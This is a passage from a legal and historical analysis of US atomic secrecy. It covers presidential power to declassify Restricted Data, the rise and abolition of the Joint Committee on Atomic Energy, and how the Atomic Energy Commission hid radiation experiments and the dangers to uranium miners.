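The stockpile count relates mainly to military use, so the two departments would normally hold it as Formerly Restricted Data. They must agree to publish it, and the president decides if they disagree. But section 142 expressly gives the president this power only over Restricted Data on military use, and the regulation, which also requires a joint decision for data that have already left that category, does not mention the president. If both secretaries want to keep the count secret, no provision expressly lets the president publish it, but the president may authorise the Defense Department to give it to another government to verify a treaty, again under a cooperation agreement.

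If the cable records only who said what at the talks, it is national security information. The State Department can declassify it, and the president almost certainly can too. Wellerstein points out that documents about North Korean or Iranian weapons may contain no Restricted Data but be secret because of what they reveal about American intelligence sources.

But if even one sentence of the cable records an American negotiator describing a warhead component, that sentence is Restricted Data, and declassifying it requires the Energy Department's approval. If the cable reports secret details of the other side's enrichment plant, it may contain Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information, which also requires the department's approval. The department publishes guides such as *RD FRD Subject Area Indicators* to help reviewers recognise these subjects. The president could declassify the diplomatic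 parts of the cable while the nuclear passages remained classified.

### Whether a president can declassify Restricted Data alone

This question became practical in August 2022, after the FBI searched Donald Trump's home at Mar-a-Lago in Florida. Press reports suggested that agents were looking for papers on nuclear weapons. Trump's side said a standing order had declassified whatever he took home while president. Wellerstein argued that this defence was plausible for ordinary secrets but unlikely to work for Restricted Data.

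Presidents have released ordinary secrets directly. In 1994 Bill Clinton declassified about 45 million pages in the National Archives with a single order. Wellerstein found no sign that anyone thought Clinton lacked the power. He still expected a real declassification to leave a record. It would also have to cover the information wherever it appeared, and officials would have to change their guidelines. He wrote that Trump seemed to be claiming the documents had been "secretly declassified".

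Wellerstein's argument about Restricted Data rests on the text of the Act. Congress described in detail how information leaves the category, put the Energy Department in charge, and let the president decide only when two departments disagree. It also gave the president other express powers, including the power to share data with allies. Wellerstein inferred that Congress would have included a general power to declassify if it had meant presidents to have one. A president may be free to ignore an executive order because any president can rewrite it, but that reasoning does not apply to a statute.

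The Act's amendment history strengthens this inference. In 1992, soon after the Soviet Union collapsed, Congress provided that "notwithstanding any other law, the President may publicly release" Restricted Data about the American stockpile. The president could do so only if the United States and the members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, agreed to release such data reciprocally. Congress removed the clause in 1994, when it created the power to share data for treaty verification. A president who could already publish Restricted Data at will would not have needed permission, let alone conditional permission. Congress may have written the clause only to remove doubt, but the opening words suggest that it thought other law would prevent the release.

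The case for the president's power to disclose Restricted Data rests on the Constitution. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court said that the president's authority over national security information comes mainly from the role of commander in chief and does not depend on a grant from Congress. If so, a statute that stops a president from revealing a military fact may intrude on that role. A president might need to reveal a weapon's capability during a crisis to deter an attack. Wellerstein acknowledges that Congress might lack the power to punish a president for releasing Restricted Data, because punishment could interfere with the president's work as commander in chief. He also notes that the born secret rule might be unconstitutional, in which case it would not validly restrict the president.

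*Egan* supports the president's case less than it first appears to, because it concerned a worker whom the Navy had denied a security clearance, and no statute told the president to do otherwise. The Court also said that judges usually defer to the executive on such matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", as it has for Restricted Data. The president's case is stronger for Formerly Restricted Data, because section 142 treats that material as defence information, which presidents have long controlled. The Energy Department answers that Formerly Restricted Data remains classified under the Act and outside the presidential order.

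No court has settled the question. In June 2023 federal prosecutors charged Trump under the Espionage Act with unlawfully keeping defence documents, one of which bore a Formerly Restricted Data marking. A judge dismissed the case in July 2024 because she found the special counsel's appointment unlawful, and she did not rule on whether Trump had declassified anything. Judging by the Act's text and history, Wellerstein has the better argument for Restricted Data. But the constitutional objection is serious, and it would be strongest in a military emergency, when a court would be least willing to overrule a president.

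### How far the Act limits a president

The Act's strongest limit on presidents is that they cannot change the definition of Restricted Data by adding or removing subjects. Congress also wrote the main rule on access. Before most people can see Restricted Data, the government must investigate their "character, associations, and loyalty", and the Energy Department must find that their access will not endanger security. The department can waive the investigation if that is clearly consistent with the national interest. The armed forces can clear their own people under comparable standards.

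The limit on release is weaker than it looks because the secretary of energy, who now exercises the Commission's powers, has no protection from dismissal, unlike the commissioners under the 1946 Act. A president who wanted to publish the warhead sketch could tell the secretary to find that it posed no undue risk, and replace a secretary who refused. For data on military use, the president needs only one of the two secretaries to favour release, because the president decides when they disagree. The Act therefore forces a president to involve other officials and leave a record. That would prevent a secret declassification of the kind Trump claimed, but it would only delay a determined president.

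A president who disclosed Restricted Data would also be unlikely to be punished. Section 227 lists officials, service members, contractors and licensees but does not name the president. Section 224 applies to anyone, but prosecutors would have to prove that the president intended the disclosure to harm the United States or help another country, or had reason to believe it would. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Trump v. United States*, presidents have had at least presumptive immunity from prosecution for official acts.

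Presidents have more direct influence over the regulation than over the Act. In April 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department and other agencies to put expiry dates on their energy regulations, including those issued under the Atomic Energy Act. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule issued in May, would have made 10 CFR 1045 lapse after five years unless the secretary extended it. The department had left out regulations it thought could not lawfully expire, so it evidently believed this one could. It withdrew the rule on 9 July after critical comments but kept an identical proposal pending, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). If 10 CFR 1045 lapsed, the statutory definition would remain in force without the presumption that basic science is open, the ban on hiding embarrassing facts or the rule that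 only two officials can classify private ideas.

These limits do more to stop a president from releasing nuclear information than from concealing it. The Act requires the Energy Department to declassify what it safely can, but it sets no deadline and lets the department judge what is safe, so a president can keep information secret if officials do nothing. If the information falls outside the definition of Restricted Data, the president can often classify it by executive order. Executive capture depends mainly on concealment, and sections 11(y) and 142 give no one outside the executive branch, including Congress, a right to see what a president hides.

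## How the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy gained and lost its power, 1947 to 1977

Congress's right to see nuclear secrets came from another part of the Act, the few paragraphs that created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. In a 1961 study, Harold Green, a former Commission lawyer, and Alan Rosenthal, a political scientist, called it "probably the most powerful congressional committee in the history of the nation". They returned to the subject in *Government of the Atom* (1963). According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 history that draws heavily on their work, the committee became stronger than anyone had planned, as much because of its members' personalities and the circumstances of the time as because of its legal powers.

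### A loosely drafted committee

The 1946 Act gave the committee nine members from each house and limited each party's share, but it did not specify which house would supply the chairman, how a joint committee would send bills to two separate chambers, or how it would handle nominations that only the Senate confirms. Green and Rosenthal thought the drafters may have had in mind the wartime practice in which the four chairmen of the House and Senate committees on appropriations and military affairs approved the Manhattan Project's disguised budget requests among themselves and kept the secret without formal rules.

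By custom, the leaders who appointed the members chose senior people from across the country's regions, including some who also sat on the armed services and foreign relations committees. Senators chaired the committee until 1953, when Representative Sterling Cole took over. The 1954 Act made the chair alternate between the houses with each new Congress. A motion passed if a majority of all 18 members supported it, so nine senators and one representative could in principle outvote the other eight representatives.

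Members kept their other committee seats when they joined, and few left. Chet Holifield of California and Melvin Price of Illinois joined on 2 August 1946, the day after Truman signed the Act, and both were still members in 1974. Commissioners served five-year terms, so the legislators often knew the programme's history better than the people running it.

Congress limited most committees at the time to four professional and six clerical employees, but the Joint Committee averaged about 20 staff and set their pay itself. It could borrow people and facilities from the agencies it oversaw. An armed guard protected its offices, where the staff kept classified papers in vaults.

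### How each power worked

The Joint Committee was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could write legislation, and every bill that dealt mainly with atomic energy went to it. A senior committee member in each house usually introduced the administration's proposal, the committee held one set of hearings, and it then sent identical bills to both chambers. Members therefore lacked the choice they have on most subjects, where separate House and Senate committees write rival bills.

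The Joint Committee's only serious rivals were the appropriations committees, which controlled the money. From 1951 the Senate let up to three of the Joint Committee's senators sit with its appropriators when they considered atomic spending. The House refused to give the Joint Committee's representatives the same privilege. Observers reported that House appropriators saw the Joint Committee as an "irresponsible newcomer".

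When the two houses pass different versions of a bill, a temporary conference committee usually negotiates a single text. For atomic energy bills, the conferees all came from the Joint Committee, so the people who had written a bill also settled any dispute over it. Only four of the annual bills authorising the Commission's work between 1958 and 1977 needed a conference.

The Commission had a duty to keep the committee "fully and currently informed," so the committee received secrets regularly. The Commission sent it a classified progress report twice a year and wrote separate letters about particular events, and the two staffs spoke daily. In December 1955 the Commission's acting chairman, Willard Libby, wrote to Senator Clinton Anderson, then the committee's chairman, about plans for the next nuclear tests in the Pacific. In a follow-up letter, Strauss (1956), the Commission's chairman,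 told Anderson the exact hour of the public announcement two days in advance.

In 1954 Congress extended the duty to keep the committee informed to the Defense Department, for anything involving atomic energy. Other agencies, including the State Department and the Central Intelligence Agency, had only to answer the committee's requests. According to the Eisenhower Foundation, the Bureau of the Budget, which reviewed bills for the president, advised Eisenhower to sign the 1954 bill but warned him that some provisions would expose executive decisions to closer scrutiny and could complicate the programme's administration.

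The word "currently" mattered as much as "fully". By insisting on information while a decision was pending, the Joint Committee helped to make the decision instead of only criticising it afterwards. Green and Rosenthal found that the committee exerted most of its influence this way, and much less through legislation. They thought executive privilege, the president's claim to keep internal advice confidential, had become "almost meaningless" in this field.

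But the Atomic Energy Commission did not tell the committee everything. Its minutes record a discussion of a letter to the committee about publicity for the 1958 Hardtack tests. One commissioner had not approved the plan, and an official suggested sending the committee that commissioner's separate views. The general manager replied that such letters did not normally mention disagreements among the commissioners.

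The committee gained influence over the Commission's budget through authorisation bills. In Congress, one law usually authorises a programme and another supplies the money. The 1946 Act had authorised the Commission's work permanently, so at first the committee had no yearly bill to use as leverage. The 1954 Act required authorisation for new construction and land purchases. Congress widened the requirement in 1957 and extended it in 1963 to everything the Commission did. From 1957 the committee also used these bills to start projects that the president opposed.

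Confirmation hearings let the committee's senators extract promises from future commissioners. In June 1958 Eisenhower nominated John McCone, a California businessman, to replace Strauss, whose term ended that month. The Joint Committee scheduled McCone's hearing for 2 July. In public and closed sessions, he assured members that he shared their view of how the Commission should work. He later supported their programmes even where they conflicted with the president's budget policy.

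The 1954 Act also let the committee classify information it produced. The Congressional Research Service argues that this added to the Joint Committee's power by keeping other committees from seeing the material. Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 3*, a hostile history, goes further, claiming that the committee revealed and concealed secret testimony at will. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1974) described much less freedom in its own published account of its work. Members kept the Commission's classification markings until the Commission changed them, and they often had the Commission's experts check their speeches and articles. The committee had reason to present itself as careful, but the Act supports its version, because section 142 gave the power to declassify Restricted Data to the Commission, not the committee.

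### The legislative veto and the waiting periods

In 1951 Congress told the Commission to send the committee any plan to share Restricted Data with another country, then wait 30 days while Congress was in session before carrying it out. Congress later added waiting periods for other decisions, including long-term electricity contracts, the prices the government guaranteed to pay for plutonium, the terms for enriching customers' uranium, and additions to the list of controlled nuclear materials. Most lasted 30 or 45 days. The committee usually held a hearing promptly, and it could often waive the remaining time if it had no objection.

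The 1974 account shows that most of these provisions only imposed a waiting period, after which the decision took effect. To stop a decision, the committee had to persuade the Commission to withdraw it or Congress to pass a law. Historians commonly call all the provisions a legislative veto, and Power Magazine describes a power to nullify the acts of the White House and the military, but both descriptions overstate most of them.

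Congress gained a true veto in 1958, when it let the government share more military nuclear information and materials with allies. No such agreement could take effect for 60 days, and Congress could block it by concurrent resolution, which both houses pass and the president does not sign. The Supreme Court held vetoes of this kind unconstitutional in 1983.

The committee had no veto two years earlier, when the attorney general read the 1954 Act as permitting certain agreements to share nuclear information with other countries. In a secret letter to Eisenhower, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1956) acknowledged that this might be a strict and literal reading and that the government had negotiated in good faith, but insisted that Congress had intended something else. The members voted unanimously to recommend that the president suspend the agreements and make no more for the time being,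 but the decision remained his.

The waiting periods still had force because the Commission had to deal with the committee's 18 members on everything else. If it ignored their objection to an electricity contract, it might later need them to defend its construction budget. Green and Rosenthal thought no other committee in Congress had as wide a range of such provisions. The committee often got its way without formal action.

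### From spectator to partner, 1947 to 1953

For its first three years the committee made little use of its position. It mostly defended the Commission, particularly against the House appropriators. In one budget fight, it had to keep the Senate in session until dawn on the day before adjournment to win a compromise the Commission could accept.

The largest dispute of that period split the committee by party. In 1949 Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, an Iowa Republican who had chaired the committee for the previous two years, accused David Lilienthal, the Commission's first chairman, of "incredible mismanagement". Time reported that after four months of hearings the ten Democrats cleared Lilienthal in a 45,000-word report, and six Republicans voted against it. The inquiry showed that the committee could examine the agency at length but had little power to direct it when divided.

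The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the committee's behaviour changed within months. McMahon, the 1946 Act's sponsor, was chairman again and wanted a hydrogen bomb. Most of the commissioners opposed speeding up work on one, but Gordon Dean, McMahon's former law partner, supported it. President Truman gave the weapon top priority on 31 January 1950 and made Dean the Commission's chairman that summer.

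McMahon's committee was one of several forces behind Truman's decision to build the hydrogen bomb. Hewlett and Holl, in *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, the agency's official history, attribute the decision to pressure from both Congress and the executive branch, with Dean's support. Admirers later credited the committee with the decision, which overstates its role, and with saving the Nautilus, the first nuclear submarine, from admirals who opposed it.

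The committee kept pushing after the decision. Its staff compiled a long chronology arguing that the Commission had pursued the weapon without enthusiasm. Carl Durham, the acting chairman, told Eisenhower about it the day after his inauguration in January 1953, and Eisenhower soon asked for a copy. By then the committee had gone well beyond following the Commission's work and was giving a president its own secret history of that work, which competed with the Commission's version.

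### The quarrel with Lewis Strauss

Lewis Strauss, a retired admiral and financier who had been one of the first five commissioners, became the Commission's chairman in July 1953. Hickenlooper had suggested the appointment, according to Power Magazine, so Strauss did not arrive as an enemy of the committee. But he was also Eisenhower's personal adviser on atomic energy. The duty to inform did not mention the president's advisers, and Strauss refused to hand over some information because, he said, it would compromise confidential advice to the president.

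This exposed a weakness in the law. An official who held two posts, only one of which carried a duty to inform Congress, could try to avoid that duty by attributing a sensitive conversation to the other post. The committee's members could not tell which post Strauss had been filling during a given conversation.

Clinton Anderson, a New Mexico Democrat who became committee chairman in 1955, led the resistance. He believed Congress must take part in the work of executive agencies, and complained almost from the start that Strauss was deliberately withholding information. Strauss wanted private companies to develop nuclear power, while Anderson and other Democrats wanted the government to build reactors too. The two men had also fought over Dixon-Yates, a contract for a private group to supply electricity in place of the government-owned Tennessee Valley Authority. When Democrats complained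 that the contract was distracting the Commission from weapons, Strauss's aides carried five large boxes of documents into the hearing room, Time reported.

Time's *The Strauss Affair* dates the final break between Strauss and Anderson to early 1956. Speaking in New Mexico at Anderson's invitation, Strauss said that people who complained about the secrecy of fusion research had "a limited understanding of what is involved". That summer the Commission withheld a report on a reactor near Detroit, which tested what the committee could do in response. Mazuzan and Walker (1984) reconstructed the episode from both bodies' records in *Controlling the Atom*.

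A group of companies wanted to build a fast breeder reactor, which produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, at Lagoona Beach in Michigan. In November 1955 a small government reactor of the same general type partly melted during an experiment. On 6 June 1956 the Commission's outside safety advisers wrote that they had too little information to be sure the companies could run the reactor at Lagoona Beach without danger to the public. The Commission did not send this letter to the Joint Committee.

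The committee's members learned of the advisers' warning because the commissioners disagreed. On 28 June Strauss told a House appropriations subcommittee that the companies would break ground on 8 August and that he intended to be there, although the Commission had not yet approved construction. The next day Commissioner Thomas Murray, who often clashed with Strauss, read the advisers' conclusions to the same subcommittee to support a request for more research money. Murray also went to see Anderson because he feared that the Commission would ignore the warning.

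Anderson formally demanded the letter on 9 July. The commissioners met without Murray two days later. Their general manager, Kenneth Fields, argued that handing it over would damage the Commission's work as a regulator. Harold Price, who ran the licensing staff, thought outsiders would misread it, because his staff and the advisers normally negotiated until both were satisfied. These arguments were serious, since advisers may write less frankly if they expect politicians to publish their drafts, and this letter was one step in an unfinished process.

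The Commission sent the letter on 13 July but asked the committee to keep it "administratively confidential". The committee sent it back the same day. Anderson repeated the demand, citing the public's interest in knowing the hazards, and passed the substance of the warning to Michigan's governor. According to Mazuzan and Walker, the Commission then explained that it felt obliged to request confidentiality but that the committee could refuse. It offered to discuss the principle in private, but the committee did not reply.

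On 1 August the Commission approved construction by three votes to one, with Murray against. The permit barred the companies from operating the reactor until they had solved the safety problems. The commissioners made sure that the Joint Committee learned of the decision before Michigan, the companies or the press did. Anderson compared the proceedings to the Star Chamber, an English court notorious for secret trials, and Holifield asked the president to have the permit withdrawn.

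Neither Anderson nor Holifield could cancel the permit. On 4 August, the day the Commission issued it, they and the committee's staff director met a trade union official and considered legal action by the committee. They dropped the idea as unrealistic and probably illegal. Later that month Harold Green, who went on to study the committee with Rosenthal, helped union staff plan a challenge. On 31 August, three unions asked the Commission for a hearing.

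While the commissioners were preparing that hearing, they learned that Price had given the companies a copy of the letter in June, which made it hard to keep calling it an internal document. In October the commissioners released the letter and told the committee that asking for confidentiality had been "a mistake". They granted the unions a hearing but refused to suspend the permit in the meantime. In 1957 the committee secured a law requiring more formal and open procedures for licensing reactors.

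The committee got the document, an apology and a new law, but it did not stop the reactor. It was also lucky that Murray was willing to talk and that Strauss could not dismiss a fellow commissioner. Under a single director with loyal deputies, the letter might have stayed in the files until after construction began. The letter was also not a nuclear secret, so anyone could lawfully read it, and Murray had already put its conclusions on the record. A committee member who learned of a similar warning about a bomb could not have sent it to a governor.

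The quarrel hurt Strauss later. He declined another term in 1958, and the next year Eisenhower nominated him as secretary of commerce. Anderson was not on the Senate committee considering the nomination, but he testified before it for two days. Time's *The Inquisition* describes a 42-page attack whose first charge was that Strauss had withheld information from the Joint Committee. Anderson then sat behind a friendly senator and supplied him with questions. The Senate rejected Strauss in June 1959.

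That defeat gave later chairmen a strong reason to cooperate with the committee, which the statute had not done because it set no penalty for failing to inform the committee. The committee could summon witnesses and papers, but first it had to know what to ask for. Its real sanctions were political, and this one took three years and owed much to personal dislike.

### Why the committee prevailed after 1958

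With Strauss gone, the committee strengthened its position with little resistance. James Ramey, who as its executive director had demanded documents from the Commission, became a commissioner in the 1960s and served until 1973. In 1960 Craig Hosmer, a Republican member of the committee, complained of a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the Commission. He wanted a law to settle the division, which then depended on personalities and custom.

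The committee owed part of this success to the text of the statute. Herbert Jasper, who studied the committee for the Congressional Research Service in 1975, thought the Commission might have ignored its duty to inform the committee if that duty had appeared only in a congressional resolution. The committee also had the exclusive right to handle atomic energy bills, including amendments to the Atomic Energy Act. Its members therefore handled the bills that enlarged their own powers, and each new power made the next easier to obtain.

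The 1946 act's main provisions were already in force during the committee's passive years, when it did little with them. The committee gained power because McMahon and Anderson demanded information and punished people who withheld it. They also faced weak opposition. H. L. Nieburg, a political scientist who studied the committee's dealings with the Eisenhower administration, traced its success to the executive's inability or unwillingness to make an effective counterclaim. A president who had ordered the Commission to refuse the committee's demands might have won, although the committee could have retaliated through the budget.

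Secrecy strengthened the committee's position in Congress, even though the committee was supposed to penetrate that secrecy on Congress's behalf. Other committees had no access to Restricted Data, and few other members knew or cared much about atomic energy, so most of Congress depended on the committee and tended to accept its judgement. Stuart Symington, a senior senator on both the armed services and foreign relations committees, joined in 1971 partly to learn facts about nuclear weapons that the military had refused to give him elsewhere.

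The committee's members also agreed that they wanted more reactors, more nuclear ships and better weapons, and they refused to accept budget ceilings that stood in the way. Green and Rosenthal considered this "positive sense of mission" more distinctive than the committee's joint form. They concluded that the country would almost certainly have spent substantially less on atomic energy under ordinary committees. When the committee overruled presidents, it was usually to make them do more. Its record is therefore good evidence that legislators can force their way into a secret programme, but much weaker evidence that they will restrain one they support.

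It also helped the committee that the same party controlled both houses throughout its existence. The majority party held five of the nine seats from each house, which gave it ten votes to eight. If different parties had controlled the House and Senate, each party would have had nine votes, and a tied motion would have failed.

### The end of the committee

Dixy Lee Ray, a marine biologist, became the Commission's chairman in 1973 and quickly reorganised its staff. The committee had always insisted on the final say over such changes, but Ray went ahead without its approval. Some committee members resented this and others admired it. Jasper concluded from the episode that a united committee almost always won, but that a chairman with enough support inside the Commission could beat a divided committee.

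By then, the Joint Committee's members were more divided. Public concern about reactor safety was growing, and some members began to doubt the case for promoting nuclear power. Others wanted the committee to cover all forms of energy. It set up an energy subcommittee in 1973, but the members never agreed on a new purpose.

The committee's hold on information had also become a grievance in Congress. In July 1974 Symington proposed that the committee's senators report regularly to the full Senate on nuclear matters. The committee backed a broader bill, which required it to report yearly to both houses, in unclassified form as far as possible. The Office of Management and Budget's *Enrolled Bill S. 3802* (1974), a memorandum to President Ford, noted that many members of Congress felt inadequately informed despite the committee's many publications. The Commission thought those publications and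 the committee's hearings already served the bill's purpose. Ford signed the bill in December.

In autumn 1974 President Ford signed the law that abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. Critics had long objected that one agency both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over weapons and research. The Joint Committee survived, but it now had two agencies to oversee instead of one. In October the House gave its Interior Committee a continuing role in reviewing civilian nuclear energy, which ended the Joint Committee's monopoly in that area.

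Opponents now attacked the shared purpose that had once made the committee strong. In 1976 Common Cause, a campaign group for open government, accused it of promoting nuclear power on behalf of the industry. House Democrats wanted slower nuclear development and more attention to public health, the environment and the spread of nuclear weapons, and in January 1977 they stripped the committee of most of its remaining power. Its formal rights to information had hardly changed since 1954, but it no longer had the allies to defend its position.

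On 5 August 1977 both houses voted to abolish the Joint Committee, and the abolition became law on 20 September. The US Code's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* records that Congress kept the right to be "fully and currently informed" but divided it among the ordinary House and Senate committees that dealt with each part of the subject. Those committees also received the Joint Committee's files, with duplicates available where more than one had a claim.

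## What atomic secrecy concealed from the public and from Congress, 1947 to 1977

In the 1990s a presidential inquiry opened many of the Atomic Energy Commission's files from the Joint Committee's years and found a good deal of evidence that officials had misused secrecy. That evidence counts against the view that a statute and a congressional overseer prevent such misuse.

### The radiation experiments

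In January 1994 President Clinton appointed 14 private citizens, most of them experts in medicine, ethics, law or history, to investigate radiation experiments the government had sponsored between 1944 and 1974. He ordered agencies to give them any relevant document, secret or not. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report*, published in 1995, puts the number of experiments at nearly 4,000. The government had also deliberately released radiation into the environment several hundred times, usually to test weapons or equipment or to see how radiation spread. In late 1993 Congress's auditors had known of only 13 such releases.

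These totals overstate the Commission's misconduct. Other agencies sponsored some of the experiments, and most involved small doses of radioactive tracers that probably hurt nobody. The research also helped produce new treatments, including radioactive iodine for thyroid cancer. But doctors in the 1940s and 1950s commonly experimented on patients without telling them, and some chose subjects who could not easily refuse. *Military Medical Ethics* describes a study, sponsored by Quaker Oats and the Commission, in which more than 70 boys at a state school in Massachusetts ate cereal containing radioactive iron and calcium.

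Commission officials misused secrecy most plainly over the plutonium injections. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to measure how much of it the body retained. According to the House Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and Power's *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs* (1986), the doctors had expected all the patients to die within ten years, but seven lived longer, five of them for more than 20 years.

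The Manhattan Project began the plutonium injections, and the Commission inherited the records in January 1947. A month earlier, Hymer Friedell, the project's former deputy medical director, had recommended releasing a report on two of the patients because it contained nothing that the declassification rules protected. The Commission refused twice to release it, according to the Advisory Committee's *The AEC's Reaction*. In February, a declassification officer refused because he or she thought the patients had probably consented but could find no record of it, and warned of "a devastating lawsuit". In July, Argonne National Laboratory asked again, reporting that the directors of its biology and health divisions saw no harm to the national interest in releasing the report. The Commission refused again because the doctors had not given the plutonium as treatment.

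By then the Commission had made this a general policy. In April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood told its declassification chief that officials were to release nothing about human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and were to classify such documents as secret. Deseret News' *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) quotes the instruction. The source notes to the Advisory Committee's *ACHRE Report* show that insurance and public relations staff reviewed medical papers before declassification until at least April 1949. In one case the insurance branch worried that a paper might "arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees.

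The Commission's general manager, Carroll Wilson, also wrote two letters in 1947 requiring that research on patients offer some hope of helping them and that the patients agree to it. The November letter required "informed consent in writing". Seventeen of the 18 plutonium injections came before the letters and met neither condition. The Commission would declassify only experiments that met the new conditions, so rules meant to protect future patients gave it a reason to keep the earlier injections secret. The rules did little for future patients either, since the Advisory Committee found little evidence that the Commission had told its researchers about the conditions. A full scientific report on the injections, completed in 1950, stayed closed to the public until 1971, although safety procedures for plutonium workers relied on it. The surviving patients did not learn what doctors had injected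 into them until 1974.

Congress's definition of Restricted Data did not require any of this secrecy. It limited what counted as a nuclear secret but did not stop officials from classifying other papers for other reasons. The Commission had taken over the Army's classification system along with its files, and early Cold War guidelines let officials protect the government's "prestige" as well as national security.

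In 1951 President Truman issued an order that, for the first time, limited classification to matters of national security, though it left alone anything a statute already protected. On paper, executive classification now allowed less secrecy than the Commission had practiced. Officials got around the limit by telling researchers that information was unclassified but should still be kept from the press. The Advisory Committee found that officials reportedly still cited bad publicity in the early 1970s as a reason to withhold details of the plutonium injections. The Commission had also at times denied that it experimented on people, even while its isotopes division advertised the results of such work.

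It is unclear how much of this the Joint Committee knew. The Commission had a duty to report its activities, and its general manager had thought human experiments important enough to write rules about. Either the Commission told the Joint Committee about the injections and the committee's members did not get the news to the patients, or the Commission failed to report a serious matter and nobody enforced its duty to do so.

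A House subcommittee with none of the Joint Committee's privileges later learned much of the story by asking the Department of Energy. In June 1984 its chairman, Richard Ottinger, requested a list of human experiments, and the department replied in September. Two years later the subcommittee's staff published descriptions of 31 experiments on about 695 people and urged the department to trace and compensate the subjects. The Joint Committee could have made the same request in any year of its existence, although Ottinger's task was easier than a member's would have been in 1950, because by 1984 the experiments were old and many of the records were open.

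The Advisory Committee concluded that the secrecy, and the dishonesty that followed it, had probably done more damage than the radiation, according to AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995). In a few cases, patients or their families had also lost the chance to seek redress because of the secrecy.

### Fallout

By the mid-1950s many Americans were worried about fallout, the radioactive dust that nuclear tests scattered around the world. Government researchers were measuring how much of it people absorbed, partly by testing the bones of stillborn infants. They used a cover story to collect the bones. The Advisory Committee found clear evidence that officials kept this sampling secret for the sake of public relations. It had trouble finding any national security reason given at the time, and surviving participants could not easily reconstruct one.

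The Joint Committee did bring facts about fallout into the open. Chet Holifield, who chaired its special subcommittee on radiation, announced two weeks of public hearings for May and June 1957 and asked the Commission to cooperate. *The Nature of Radioactive Fallout and Its Effects on Man* (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1957) set out the plan for the hearings, with guidance for witnesses and an outline of the subjects. The published record filled three volumes and 2,216 pages. It included facts about weapons that the public had not heard before and scientists' arguments over whether any dose of radiation was too small to do harm.

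The hearings were mostly friendly, with only one or two sharp exchanges, and they came after the public had become alarmed. In his letter to the Commission, Holifield described fallout as already a "subject of serious concern to the Congress and the people". The Joint Committee was good at getting answers to a question voters were asking, but no voters were asking about the plutonium patients, because nobody outside the programme knew they existed.

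### The uranium miners

Uranium mining killed far more people than the experiments are known to have killed. In 1948 the Commission offered a guaranteed price for all the ore American mines could produce, and several thousand men, many of them Navajo, went to work on the Colorado Plateau. Underground, they breathed radon, a radioactive gas whose decay products lodge in the lungs. By 1990, lung cancer had killed 410 of the 4,100 miners in a long-running government study, according to the Advisory Committee's *The Uranium Miners*. About 75 such deaths would have been expected in a group that size.

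The Commission had good reason to expect lung cancer among uranium miners. Researchers had identified the disease in central European miners in 1879, and early readings in American mines showed more radon than in the European ones. In 1948 Merril Eisenbud, a health specialist in the Commission's New York office, recommended writing safety requirements into the contracts with mine operators. The office already enforced similar requirements for beryllium, a toxic metal used in bombs. Headquarters replied that the Atomic Energy Act gave it no authority over safety in uranium mines, and moved uranium buying from New York to Washington. The legal problem was much the same for both materials, but beryllium made people ill quickly and newspapers had reported the deaths, while the miners' cancers took more than ten years to appear.

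The Public Health Service began measuring radon in the mines in 1949. To get into privately owned mines, its researchers promised the owners not to alarm the miners by warning them. A 1952 press release announced that the researchers had found "no evidence of health damage from radioactivity", when it was too early for cancers to show. The report, which went only to officials and mining companies, warned that conditions could seriously affect the workers' health. Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute said that his director, at the Commission's request, ordered him to cut the European cancer figures from a lecture that year. In January 1956 a Commission official told its medical advisers in a closed meeting that the tentative decision was to "sit tight".

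Classification played only a small part in concealing the danger to the miners. The Advisory Committee found no evidence that officials cited national security as a reason for leaving the mines unventilated. Officials kept the danger quiet by limiting who received reports, editing lectures and not telling the miners. A law that defines secret information does not cover this kind of concealment, but a legislator might uncover it by asking good questions.

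Congress heard about the problem in 1959, when Duncan Holaday, who directed the Public Health Service's study, testified that early readings in American mines had been considerably higher than the published European figures. That summer the Commission arranged inspections of the mines it leased out, and radon levels there fell sharply within ten months, but most mines were private. In March the Commission's general counsel had advised that nothing in the Act's history suggested Congress meant the Commission to regulate mining. The Advisory Committee could not see why the Commission had not asked Congress to clarify this. The Joint Committee could also have written a bill to settle the matter.

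The Joint Committee's main hearings on the subject, *Radiation Exposure of Uranium Miners*, ran from May to August 1967. That year the secretary of labor, Willard Wirtz, used a 1936 law to issue the first enforceable federal limit on radon in mines that supplied the government. Wirtz told Congress that after 17 years of debate there had been no adequate standards or inspections "when the hearings were called", which suggests that the prospect of hearings helped to produce the limit. The limit came eight years after Holaday's testimony. As late as 1979, a statement at a hearing of the Senate Special Committee on Aging said there was "now" evidence that the Commission had known early on that mines were unsafe.

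### What the rest of Congress could learn

The Joint Committee's exclusive access to Restricted Data meant that most legislators could not judge whether the committee was doing its job. Eugene McCarthy of Minnesota, then a member of the House, objected to this in 1956. He proposed rotating the committee's House members so that more representatives would gradually learn about atomic energy, according to *The Watchdog Committee Question*, a secret paper that Warner, a CIA officer, wrote for colleagues around 1966. Rotation, which did not happen, would have spread knowledge but left the committee less experienced.

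Senator Stuart Symington's experience shows how narrow the access was. He joined the Joint Committee in 1971, partly to get the weapons facts that the military had refused him. He already belonged to the small Senate subcommittee that oversaw the CIA, and in January 1966 he had reported to the Senate on a tour of about 15 CIA stations abroad. In his case, executive secrecy had been easier for a legislator to penetrate than statutory secrecy.

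Once he had access to atomic information, Symington tried to give more people access with his 1974 reporting bill. The bill called for two reports in each session, but the Joint Committee's substitute cut this to one a year, as the Office of Management and Budget's file shows.

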